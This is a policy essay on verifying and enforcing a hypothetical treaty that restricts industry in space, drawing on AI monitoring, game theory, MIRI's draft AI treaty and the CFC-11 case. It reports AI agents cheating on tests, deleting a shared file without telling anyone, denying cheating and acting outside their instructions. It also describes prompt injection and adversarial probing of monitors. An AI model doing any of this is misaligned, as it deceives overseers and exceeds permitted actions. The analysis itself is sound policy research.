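How sure should a government be before it acts? Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the harm that acting now would prevent if it is, and C the harm done by acting against an innocent party. Acting is better than doing nothing when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + L).

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If missing a violation is nine times as bad as punishing an innocent party, the threshold drops to 10 per cent. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1 per cent, and every alarm from the first screening would justify action, including the hundred false ones. This illustrates Fenwick's worry about extreme stakes, because anyone who believes that a colony could end humanity can set L so high that almost no evidence is needed.

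It helps to start with actions that do little harm if the alarm is false. Asking a mine for its power records does almost no harm, so a 2 per cent chance of a violation is enough to justify it. Holding a cargo ship on the ground for a month requires better evidence, and destroying one in flight requires near certainty.

Waiting usually improves the evidence, but it uses up warning time. In the earlier example with ten doublings of warning, six months of checking uses half a doubling if the industry doubles every year. If it doubles every month, the same check uses six of the ten, and the site grows 64-fold in the meantime. The evidence threshold should therefore fall as the point of no return approaches, so the most urgent decisions will also rest on the weakest evidence.

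Governments won't all want the same threshold. Most of the harm from a false accusation falls on the country whose company is accused, while a country that fears attack from the new base suffers more from delay. They would find it easier to agree on a threshold before they knew which side of an accusation they would be on.

### A defector with its own AI

The errors so far have been accidental. A state able to build industry on an asteroid would probably have AI about as capable as the monitor's, and could use it to cause errors deliberately.

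Faking a convincing paper trail used to take many people, any of whom might make a mistake or tell someone. Language models can now produce years of matching invoices, test reports and emails for a mining project that doesn't exist. But the forger doesn't control other records, such as a supplier's own accounts, a foreign port's customs data or another country's satellite images. The monitor should give those records the most weight and give little to an unusually tidy file from the accused.

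Decoys have the opposite purpose. A defector could set up lawful projects that look like violations in order to trigger false alarms. If ten decoys a year passed both checks in the example above, the chance that a surviving alarm was real would fall from 63 per cent to about 13 per cent. Each decoy would also use up an investigation and end in an embarrassing apology. Building decoys on asteroids would be expensive, but placing a suspicious purchase order on Earth would cost very little.

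The defector could also attack the monitor's models. A tender document might contain hidden instructions to the language model that processes it, a trick known as indirect prompt injection. A defector with a copy of the monitor's image classifier could test roof shapes and paint patterns until it classified a rocket plant as a warehouse.

The security startup Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break the safeguards of AI models. In the November 2026 contest, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attackers succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models and in 11.4 per cent against the least resistant. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.997^1000). These contests weren't about hiding factories, so the figures are only a rough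 guide. But a defector with a copy of the monitoring model could practise in private and use only the attack that worked. Keeping the model secret would make that harder, but it would also stop other governments from examining a model whose findings they have to accept.

The most detailed treatment of such adversaries is Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Scher and Thiergart assume the cheat is a well-resourced state. They judge that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research before anyone could use them. They are more hopeful about physical access, which can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, and about whistleblowers and interviews.

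In an appendix to the study, Scher and Thiergart consider whether highly capable AI would defeat verification altogether. Security planners currently assume that a top-priority operation by a leading cyber power involves roughly 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A future operation might involve something more like 100,000 AI workers at or above the level of human experts. Many safeguards are built into hardware that takes a long time to replace, and even trusted cryptography might fail. AI could also strengthen the defence, unless the system guarding the agreement had its own goals and sabotaged it. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design mechanisms now that would withstand superintelligent AI.

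Their subject is AI development, and the space case seems somewhat easier. A defector can forge documents about a power plant, but the plant will still produce heat, which gets harder to hide as the industry grows. Sensors that measure heat and mass should stay useful for longer than software that checks documents, provided nobody can tamper with the sensors or their data.

### Could states trust an AI's verdict today?

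A government would want to know whether the AI had done the work honestly and competently. Several tests published in 2026 give reason to doubt the AI's honesty.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and never reported the deletion. An agent told to clear a backlog of alarms might close them without investigating.

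In the results published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

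If the best of these rates carried over to the monitor, the model would cheat in about 800 of 100,000 screenings a year. There is no good reason to expect exactly that rate, because the sample was only 25 scenarios and none involved judging whether a great power had broken a treaty. The ranking also creates a political problem. Models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, while models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest. China would have to accept an American model's judgment or rely on a model with a worse record.

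The British government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. Firm instructions reduce cheating but do not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test equipment.

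An AI investigator might also break rules while chasing a suspect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in another test by the institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside its instructions in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models. A monitor that hacked into a rocket company to confirm an alarm would commit a hostile act, and the company could reasonably say that the monitor had planted the evidence.

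All these tests measure behaviour that somebody noticed. A state would also worry about a model that behaved well in tests but not in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended, but lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Reviewing that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and only secondarily because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

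The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their text, though it did neither. Even so, the review gives a reason to be wary of relying on an AI's verdict, because METR's main reason for reassurance gets weaker as models become more capable, and a monitor facing a capable defector would need the most capable model available.

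Even an honest AI could be bad at the work. It might settle on its first explanation for a mine's missing metal, overlook the one record that matters, or prefer its own conclusion to a human analyst's better one, which would make it a poor second checker. None of these tests measures how well AI judges treaty violations, so they can't justify letting an AI system issue findings on its own. Using AI to narrow 100,000 cases to a hundred for people to investigate would require much less trust.

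### How doubt slows a decision

*Space Superiority Through the Spectrum of Conflict* (Galbreath, Reeves and Pumroy, 2026) describes an exercise held in January 2026 by the Mitchell Institute, an American think tank that promotes aerospace power. More than 50 experts from the armed forces, government, industry, allied forces and universities worked through imaginary conflicts in space. Four teams faced five rounds of hostile acts over 180 fictional days, starting with China moving a European company's satellite without permission and ending with a nuclear explosion in orbit.

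In the middle three rounds, the organisers told most teams who was responsible. They did not tell the team covering North America, which had to respond to a cyberattack on power supplies, explosions that cut every bridge from the Florida mainland to Cape Canaveral, and missiles from an unidentified submarine. In the final round, nobody knew who had set off the nuclear weapon.

Participants on all the teams often named lack of information as a main obstacle to choosing a response. They wanted to know who was responsible, which systems were involved, how far the effects reached, and whether anyone had intended them. Galbreath and colleagues conclude that not knowing who is responsible causes hesitation and delay, and makes both underreaction and accidental escalation more likely. The owner of a Mars base would usually be obvious, and governments would argue about intent instead.

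Workshop participants also found that acts that seemed minor or ambiguous on their own looked much more hostile alongside other rivals' acts. A monitor that produced two false alarms a week would sometimes produce several about the same country in one month, and anxious officials might think they were part of a plan. Participants also noted that clear red lines speed up decisions but encourage rivals to stay just below them. A published threshold for a finding would have the same drawback.

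The workshop's findings come from discussions among American and allied participants responding to sudden attacks, not from measurements of how long decisions took. They support the general claim that doubt delays decisions, but they don't show whether governments would need more or less than a year, the figure in the earlier travel-time table, to agree about a slowly growing factory.

### Who makes the finding

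The quickest way is for each government to judge for itself. It can use its spies and secret satellites, and it needs nobody's permission. But it can't easily show others the evidence without revealing how it got it, and Galbreath and colleagues list excessive secrecy among the obstacles to a common understanding of events in space. Governments also tend to suspect rivals and excuse friends. A government's own judgement might justify asking questions or withholding its exports, but other states would have little reason to join in on its word.

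A joint technical body, with scientists from several rival states and methods agreed in advance, would be slower but more believable. It would have to decide what to do with evidence it couldn't publish. METR faced this problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

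METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A space inspectorate could copy that arrangement, so readers would at least know how much they were taking on trust. But much of the evidence METR withheld had several plausible readings, so another group with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion. A rival state would probably assume that it would have done so.

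Publishing the raw evidence avoids some of this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra is writing about AI companies, where there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. A rule about mass or headcount would be easier to check, and outsiders could repeat the calculation from published images and launch data. Publication also lets an accused company point out an innocent explanation early. But it exposes lawful firms' trade secrets, and defectors can learn from it what the sensors detect. It also can't prove that an image is genuine unless several independent satellites photographed the same place.

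On-site inspection gives the best evidence, but a refusal to allow it is also informative. Suppose an alarm has passed two independent checks and has a 63 per cent chance of being real. If violators refuse inspection nine times in ten and innocent operators one time in ten, a refusal multiplies the odds by nine and raises the chance to about 94 per cent. If innocent operators refuse half the time, because they have military or commercial secrets to protect, the chance rises only to about 75 per cent. Good protection for secrets would therefore make a refusal stronger evidence of a violation, because innocent operators would have fewer reasons to refuse.

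On Earth, these methods would take about four and a half months in sequence if a second team took two weeks, the operator had a month to answer, and an inspection took three months. In that time, less than half of one doubling period would pass if the industry doubles yearly, but more than four would pass if it doubles monthly. Inspectors might need 33 months just to reach Mars, so they or their instruments would have to be there before the alarm.

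If a joint body needed every member's consent to publish a finding, an accused member could still block it, so the treaty would do better to require publication by a set date. Members who disagreed could attach their reasons. The body could publish its estimate of the chance of a violation rather than a verdict of guilty or innocent, along with the evidence that most affected that estimate and a list of what it had withheld. Each government could then weigh the estimate against the harm its proposed response would do if the accusation were wrong.

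## Enforcing the rule when no one is in charge

Fred Iklé, who later headed the American government's arms control agency, published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. He thought that people worried too much about how to catch cheats and too little about what would happen next. As Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé argued that detection will not deter a country that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". A forbidden factory on Mars would raise the same problem, because it could keep doubling even after an inspectorate published a flawless finding against it.

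### What better monitoring can change

Iklé had stated the principle a year earlier in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation. The risk of detection doesn't deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. As a formula, a rule deters when

d × r × L > G

where d is the chance that others detect the violation in time, r is the chance that they then respond before the point of no return, L is the loss their response imposes (including any gains it takes back), and G is the gain from defecting.

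Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which return the military situation to what it was before the agreement, from punitive ones, which go further. If a response only takes back what the violator gained, L equals G and the condition becomes d × r > 1. No probability exceeds 1, so a purely restorative response cannot deter. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The owner of a dismantled Mars factory would lose little more than the money spent building it, so deterrence would require a further penalty.

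Monitoring mainly raises d. Suppose others respond to only three in ten of the violations they detect (r = 0.3). Raising d from 0.5 to 0.95 then reduces the loss needed for deterrence from about 6.7 times the gain to 3.5 times. Perfect detection would still leave it at 3.3 times. Keeping d at 0.5 and raising r to 0.9 would reduce it more, to 2.2 times.

Monitoring should also raise r a little, because earlier warning gives governments more time to act and clearer evidence may persuade a few doubters. But Roberts notes that while America's allies often doubted its evidence of cheating, some must also have found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in a punishment. Better sensors would remove that excuse but not the reluctance to punish, and they would not change L or G.

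Another reason to expect a low r is Roberts's warning that a country may be unable to form a coalition to punish cheating that doesn't endanger its partners. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's weapons. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online companion to a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that governments would help enforce a ban on building such AI because they would fear for their own lives. Few governments would feel that way about a smelter on Mars. The dangers Deudney describes would take decades or centuries to arrive and would threaten everyone, so each government could hope that another would deal with them.

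The formula also assumes that violators weigh gains against losses. Founders who believed their colony would save humanity from extinction might accept any penalty. Stopping them would require making the project physically impossible, either by withholding essential resources or services or by using force.

### Punishment without police

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that a legal system can leave enforcement to parties outside its own institutions, and that they can coerce a lawbreaker by exclusion instead of violence. This is a reply to critics who have long doubted that international law is really law, because no police force enforces it. In medieval Iceland, private individuals enforced the law. Today, if a member of the Universal Postal Union fails to meet its obligations, the other members may stop delivering its mail.

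In the simplest kind of outcasting, a country that is denied a benefit withholds the same benefit in return. If one country closes its airspace to another's airlines, the other can do the same. That would be useless for space restraint, because responding to a forbidden settlement with a second one would destroy what remained of the rule. Human rights and environmental treaties have the same problem, and Hathaway and Shapiro describe how some avoid it by withdrawing a different benefit. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade in certain chemicals to its members, and a member that breaks the rules can lose the right to take part. A space treaty could similarly reserve rocket parts, launch services and tracking stations for members in good standing.

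The details of the scheme should depend on whether punishers are likely to do too little or too much. Where exclusion hurts those who carry it out, Hathaway and Shapiro recommend making it compulsory. Where it is too attractive, they recommend requiring a neutral ruling first or limiting the penalty to keep it proportionate. Space restraint would probably need all three measures, because a bearing maker would lose business by excluding a large customer, while a rocket company would benefit from having its main rival barred from foreign markets.

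A country may have little reason to punish a violation that did it no harm. Game theorists have studied this problem in communities whose members keep meeting new partners. Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that cooperation can survive among self-interested people because cheating one of them brings punishment from others. In one of his examples, this works even when each person knows only their own experience. Anyone who has been cheated stops cooperating, their later partners do the same, and the distrust spreads until the original cheat loses more than they gained by cheating.

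Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, thinks this result is fragile. If the players have even slightly incomplete information about one another, for example because a few may be irrational, the community has to punish the particular cheat. That requires extensive information and communication, which a shared monitor could supply.

Online marketplaces already work this way, but a seller with bad ratings can return under a new name, as a blacklisted space company could. One remedy is to give newcomers worse terms until they have earned some trust. In 2006 and 2007 many eBay sellers waited for buyers to rate them and answered bad ratings with bad ratings of their own, which probably discouraged honest complaints. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers bad ratings. States could not copy that solution, because any state that reports a violation can also be accused of one.

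The punishers also need a motive. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) models a community in which specialised enforcers punish people at some loss to themselves. They do it because everyone else would stop cooperating if they didn't. When the enforcers are powerful, the best arrangement is for them to punish a cheat once, after which everyone immediately resumes cooperating. If everyone also withdrew cooperation after someone cheated, the enforcers would have less reason to punish, because they do it to secure future cooperation. When the enforcers are weak, it is better to combine their punishments with ostracism. A few states with some ability to reach Mars would be weak enforcers, so under this model they would do better to use outcasting and force together.

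The model is also relevant to false alarms. When the whole community punishes by withdrawing cooperation, a single mistake can start a collapse. With specialised enforcers, a collapse takes two mistakes, one by a member and one by the enforcer who should have responded to it.

### From publicity to interdiction

Publicity is the mildest response, and one government can use it alone. Iklé had little faith in world opinion because people soon forget. He expected political and economic penalties to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. Publicity might therefore have some effect on a company that needed investors, insurers and recruits, but almost none on a government that had already decided to build a base.

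Refusing to supply parts is stronger than refusing permission, because it doesn't depend on the violator's obedience. A firm that won't sell bearings just keeps them. Hathaway and Shapiro give the example of a port that orders an unsafe oil tanker to stay where it is. If the crew sails anyway, the port has to use force or give up. A launch company can likewise refuse to carry a violator's cargo without needing the violator to obey, but withdrawing a launch licence is an order like the port's. A company launching its own rockets from a friendly country could ignore it.

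If people live at the base, refusing all cargo could kill them. Enforcers would have to let through food, medicine and spare parts for life support, and offer the crew passage home. They would also need to search those shipments for machine parts. An owner could exploit the exemption by keeping a large crew, since each additional person would justify more cargo.

A violator also needs to communicate with its spacecraft. NASA's Deep Space Network has stations in California, Spain and Australia because the Earth's rotation carries each one out of a distant spacecraft's view for part of the day. A country that hosted such a station could interrupt a mission by closing it. But the closure would have little effect on a violator with its own relay satellites, and losing contact could endanger the crew.

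A new base sells almost nothing, so closing markets to it would achieve little. But its owner on Earth may sell launches or internet service in many countries, and other governments could threaten that income. The threat would work best against a large company with many foreign customers.

Sanctions on a whole country impose larger losses, but they are much harder to use against a strong country. The World Trade Organization allowed Antigua to suspend up to $21 million a year in trade obligations to the United States, which had unlawfully restricted online gambling. By 2011 Antigua had not done so. It bought more than half its imports from the United States, and Hathaway and Shapiro judge that it had far more to lose than to gain by retaliating. States able to send thousands of tonnes to Mars would mostly be strong, so they would be hard to sanction too.

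A ship could be stopped at the launch site, in Earth orbit or at its destination. Earth orbit is probably the most practical place, because a ship bound for Mars may have to wait there for several tankers, and stopping the tankers would strand it without killing anyone. Blowing up the ship would scatter debris among everyone's satellites, including the monitor's. Iklé thought that political and economic penalties were unlikely to work unless backed by military ones. But he expected countries that imposed military penalties to make a "double sacrifice", accepting higher defence spending and a greater risk of an arms race.

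### Why denial leaks and force misfires

Denying supplies to a violator works only if every supplier refuses, while force may need only one willing state. Suppose any one of six suppliers could provide a violator with enough to continue, and each refuses independently with a probability of 0.8. The chance that all six refuse is 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, each supplier would have to refuse with a probability of more than 0.98.

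The true chance may be lower than 26 per cent, because each refusal makes the next one more expensive. If six suppliers share $600 million of the violator's business equally, the first to refuse gives up $100 million. Once five have refused, the sixth would have to give up all $600 million. If it sells instead, it is free-riding, since it also benefits from whatever safety the other refusals provide. With only two suppliers, the chance that both refuse is 64 per cent, which is a good reason to concentrate on products with few suppliers, such as heavy rockets.

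Suppose that any one of six states could disable the ship, and that each is 80 per cent likely to do so. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.2^6, or more than 99.9 per cent. If each were only 30 per cent likely to act, the chance would still be 88 per cent. But the same arithmetic applies to mistakes. If each state has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly treating a lawful mission as a violation, the chance that at least one attacks it is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 per cent.

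| | All six suppliers must refuse | Any one of six states can strike | Three of the six must agree to strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation, each willing with probability 0.8 | 26% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| False alarm, each willing with probability 0.05 | 1 in 64 million | 26% | 0.2% |

Requiring three states to agree would prevent nearly all wrongful attacks but very few justified ones. This depends on the states judging from independent evidence. The rule also could not physically stop a state determined to strike alone, although the others could refuse to protect it from retaliation.

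States may also be less eager to use force than is assumed in these figures. The attacker pays for the attack and faces the danger while everyone shares the benefit, so each state has a reason to wait for another to act. The state that does act may well have a private motive, such as a rival space programme or an old quarrel with the owner. Other governments would then have trouble telling enforcement from aggression.

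### When an outpost no longer needs Earth

Outcasting becomes less effective as a base needs less from Earth. Hathaway and Shapiro describe a similar limit with Burma, which was already so isolated in 2011 that other countries had few benefits left to withdraw.

A small change to a standard game shows how the threat weakens. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Wolitzky uses, two players who cooperate earn 1 each in every round, and a player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 1 + g. Suppose everyone shuns the cheat from then on, leaving the cheat with nothing. Let δ be the value of a payoff in the next round as a fraction of the same payoff now. Cooperation then pays if

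δ ≥ g ÷ (1 + g).

If the cheat can earn s per round alone, the requirement becomes

δ ≥ g ÷ (1 + g − s).

With g equal to 1, a player who would get nothing alone cooperates if δ is at least 0.5. If going it alone would yield half as much as cooperating, δ must be at least 0.67, and if it would yield nine tenths as much, 0.91. As a base makes more of its own equipment, s rises towards 1, and once it reaches 1, no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile.

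Outcasting therefore has to work sooner than force does. In the earlier example, the monitor detects a base at 1,000 tonnes and the point of no return comes at a million, ten doublings later. If the base no longer needed imports once it reached 10,000 tonnes, an embargo would have to succeed within 3.3 doublings of detection. If the base doubles every year and governments take a year to agree, the embargo has about 2.3 years to work. A base with a stockpile of chips could keep growing for that long without imports.

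The base's owner on Earth would still have property to lose, and governments could press the owner to shut the base down. That pressure would stop working if the people or AI systems running the base stopped taking orders from Earth.

### Commitments that trigger on agreed evidence

One way to raise r is for the parties to agree in advance that export licences for a project lapse on the day a joint inspectorate puts the chance of a violation above a set level. Trade would then stop unless governments acted to continue it. AI systems could check shipments against the list of suspended projects and hold any matches at every port within hours. If this raised each supplier's reliability from 0.8 to 0.98, the chance that all six would deny supplies would rise from 26 to 89 per cent.

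The trigger could instead be a measurement, such as fast growth in a base's power output while its imports stay low. But a violator could keep just below the threshold.

A stronger version builds the response into hardware. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), mentions two such options without adopting them. America and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's AI chips, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running. A space treaty might require large ships to carry a lock that keeps them from leaving Earth orbit without a code from several governments. A state that built its own guidance computers could leave the lock out, so inspectors would still have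 to examine each ship.

Automatic responses are risky because the evidence will sometimes be wrong. In the earlier example, an alarm that had passed two checks had a 63 per cent chance of being real, so more than a third of automatic responses to such alarms would hit innocent parties. A rival could also plant evidence to set off an embargo. Hathaway and Shapiro value a ruling before punishment partly because the delay lets tempers cool, and automatic responses remove that delay.

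It would make sense to automate only what governments can easily undo. A hold on shipments could begin at once and expire after 60 days unless several governments voted to renew it. If the industry doubled every year, 60 days would be about a sixth of the doubling time. A wrongly accused company could claim compensation for the delay. Force should never be automatic. Even the milder commitments would remain political promises, because a government could order its customs service not to enforce the hold. Requiring each government to deposit money that it would forfeit if it gave such an order might help a little.

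### AI agents that refuse the work

If AI agents do most of the designing, buying and scheduling for a space programme, the programme can't easily break a treaty without their help. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that generally obey the state using them but refuse to do anything that would violate a chosen treaty. It adapts a proposal for "Law-Following AI", which would hold agents to domestic law.

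In the simplest version, before the agent accepts a goal or takes a step, it looks for possible conflicts with the treaty, finds the relevant clause and works out what the clause could plausibly mean. If the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of a designated tribunal. It then estimates how likely the action is to breach the treaty, and refuses if the risk is higher than the treaty allows. To save computing power, an agent might do this only when a goal or step looks doubtful.

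An agent of this kind might decline to order 10,000 bearings for a supposed research station. Another, working for an export office, might refuse to approve the sale. Such agents would therefore make a violation harder to carry out and might make outcasting more reliable. *Treaty-Following AI* presents them as a self-enforcing commitment that needs less intrusive inspection.

The proposal would also replace a safeguard that automation removes. Human staff sometimes object to unlawful orders, leak them to the press or worry about being prosecuted later. An AI agent that follows its employer's orders regardless of the law does none of these things. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people who delegated tasks to machines often got them to cheat without explicitly asking, and machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

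The proposal's most serious gap for space restraint is its scope. It covers agents that states deploy and leaves private companies for later, although private companies launch most rockets. It also focuses on treaties about AI itself, with extensions to other subjects expected later.

Legal skill is a smaller problem than it was. In the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, judges gave anonymously entered AI-written arguments average to superior scores, though they found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. Models have improved a great deal since. Knowing whether an agent's stated reasoning actually decided its answer is harder. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of customary international law and then fail to use it. The earlier worry about models that behave well only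 in tests also applies, and a government might suspect that a rival's model had learned to favour its maker's reading of the treaty.

Even if all of that were solved, each government would still have to prove that the agents it showed to inspectors were the ones doing the work. Publishing the treaty text and the agents' standing instructions would not prove it, because a second set of agents with different instructions could be running elsewhere. A cheating government could use a freely downloadable model that nobody had trained to follow the treaty. It could also have one agent buy bearings and another buy furnaces without telling either about Mars, or keep rewording a request until an agent complied.

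Treaty-following agents would probably be most useful in governments that intend to comply, where they could catch careless violations and stop an official from starting a secret project. A government determined to cheat would avoid using them.

### The enforcement clauses in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft is a useful comparison because it is also meant to stop a dangerous technology without a world government. Under the draft, a coalition would limit the training of powerful AI systems. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council.

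The trade rules use outcasting. Members could normally buy AI chips, which inspectors would track, but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as a reason to join. Access to heavy launch services could likewise be a reason to join a space treaty, though only for countries that couldn't build large rockets themselves.

A party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council orders a challenge inspection, the country must admit inspectors to the suspected site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope that, with deadlines this short, parties will wait for a ruling before using force. A rocket factory on Earth could meet the same deadlines, but a base on Mars could do so only if inspectors or instruments were already there.

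The harshest clause permits "Protective Actions", in which any party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its facilities. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and milder measures should come first unless time is short. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop when the threat ends, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other parties agree not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards.

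Under these rules, bombing a site is easier to authorise than inspecting it. A single party can decide to attack, but an inspection requires consensus on the Council, so either the United States or China could block one. Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can prevent a state from defending itself, and that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. Their argument is reasonable if one secret project could kill everyone within months. It is much weaker for a base on Mars that might become dangerous in ten years, because there is time to collect three signatures and little excuse for attacking without them. A space treaty should probably reverse the thresholds, letting any few members demand an inspection but requiring several to agree before force is used, including some that are not the violator's rivals.

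The draft also requires a country that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice and use that time to surrender or disable its AI chips and the equipment for making them. The country remains open to attack if it later tries to build superintelligence. The Outer Space Treaty requires only a year's notice. A country could not bring a factory home from Mars in that time, so a space treaty would have to stop the country's shipments of machinery and chips on the day it gave notice.

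## What happened when violations of existing treaties were detected

No ban on settling space exists yet, so the best evidence about enforcement comes from older treaties. The four cases involve a banned gas, two nuclear programmes and a suspicious satellite. The questions for each are how long the violation ran before anyone detected it, how long it took to confirm, who responded and how, and what the result was. As far as is publicly known, AI did little of the detecting, so the cases mostly show what governments do once they have evidence.

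### An illegal gas in China

Factories once used CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol banned its production worldwide from 2010, but after 2012 the amount in the air fell more slowly than scientists expected. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the American agency NOAA, reported that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year and that someone was probably making the gas again. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* calls this the first known substantive violation of the treaty.

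At first nobody could say who was responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, bought chemicals online, tested them, and presented evidence against 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces in its report *Blowing It* (2018). A year after the first announcement, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the rise in emissions to eastern China.

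China's delegates denounced the campaigners' report at a treaty meeting in July 2018, but the government was already investigating. According to UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), the environment ministry demolished two illegal factories that month, one of them hidden behind a seafood workshop. It then inspected 1,172 companies and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan (about $200,000), before destroying a third factory in May 2019. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 26 per cent between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their 2008–2012 level (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*).

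Other governments had some leverage over China, because rich countries pay into a fund that helps developing ones switch to safer chemicals, and China had received more from it than anyone else. Japan warned that it might struggle to justify its contributions if illegal production continued, according to Yang (2024) in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*. The parties then gave the fund a part in reviewing the violation. This made financial penalties possible, as Climate Home News noted in *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*, but the parties never imposed any. Yang concludes that China avoided formal blame by acting quickly and reporting in detail. That exchange was probably worthwhile, since the Chinese government could treat the matter as a crime by small firms instead of defending itself.

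The punishments were modest, but so were the gains from cheating. Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers* (2018) quotes a company representative who said that a legal substitute cost $150 a tonne more than CFC-11. *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, describes a firm that used 850 tonnes of CFC-11 in three years. If each tonne replaced a tonne of the substitute, the firm saved about $127,500. The authorities imposed the kind of penalty Iklé wanted. They took about $300,000 from the firm in fines and confiscated profits, more than twice that saving, and an employee went to prison for ten months.

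How much of the decline the crackdown caused is less clear. Inspectors found about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at the three factories, while eastern China's annual emissions fell by about 10,000 tonnes. Other producers may have closed when they heard about the raids. But emissions of related chemicals in the region had begun falling a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did, so production may have started to decline before anyone publicly accused the producers. Scientists never located the source of the rest of the rise, partly because few monitoring stations cover the rest of Asia, Africa and South America.

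The treaty now faces a similar problem with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. Countries report lower emissions than scientists infer from measurements of the air. According to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, the parties met in November 2026, asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, but could not agree on new monitoring stations. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. Governments that neglect a monitoring network within a decade of its greatest success might not maintain one for centuries.

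### North Korea's fourteen years

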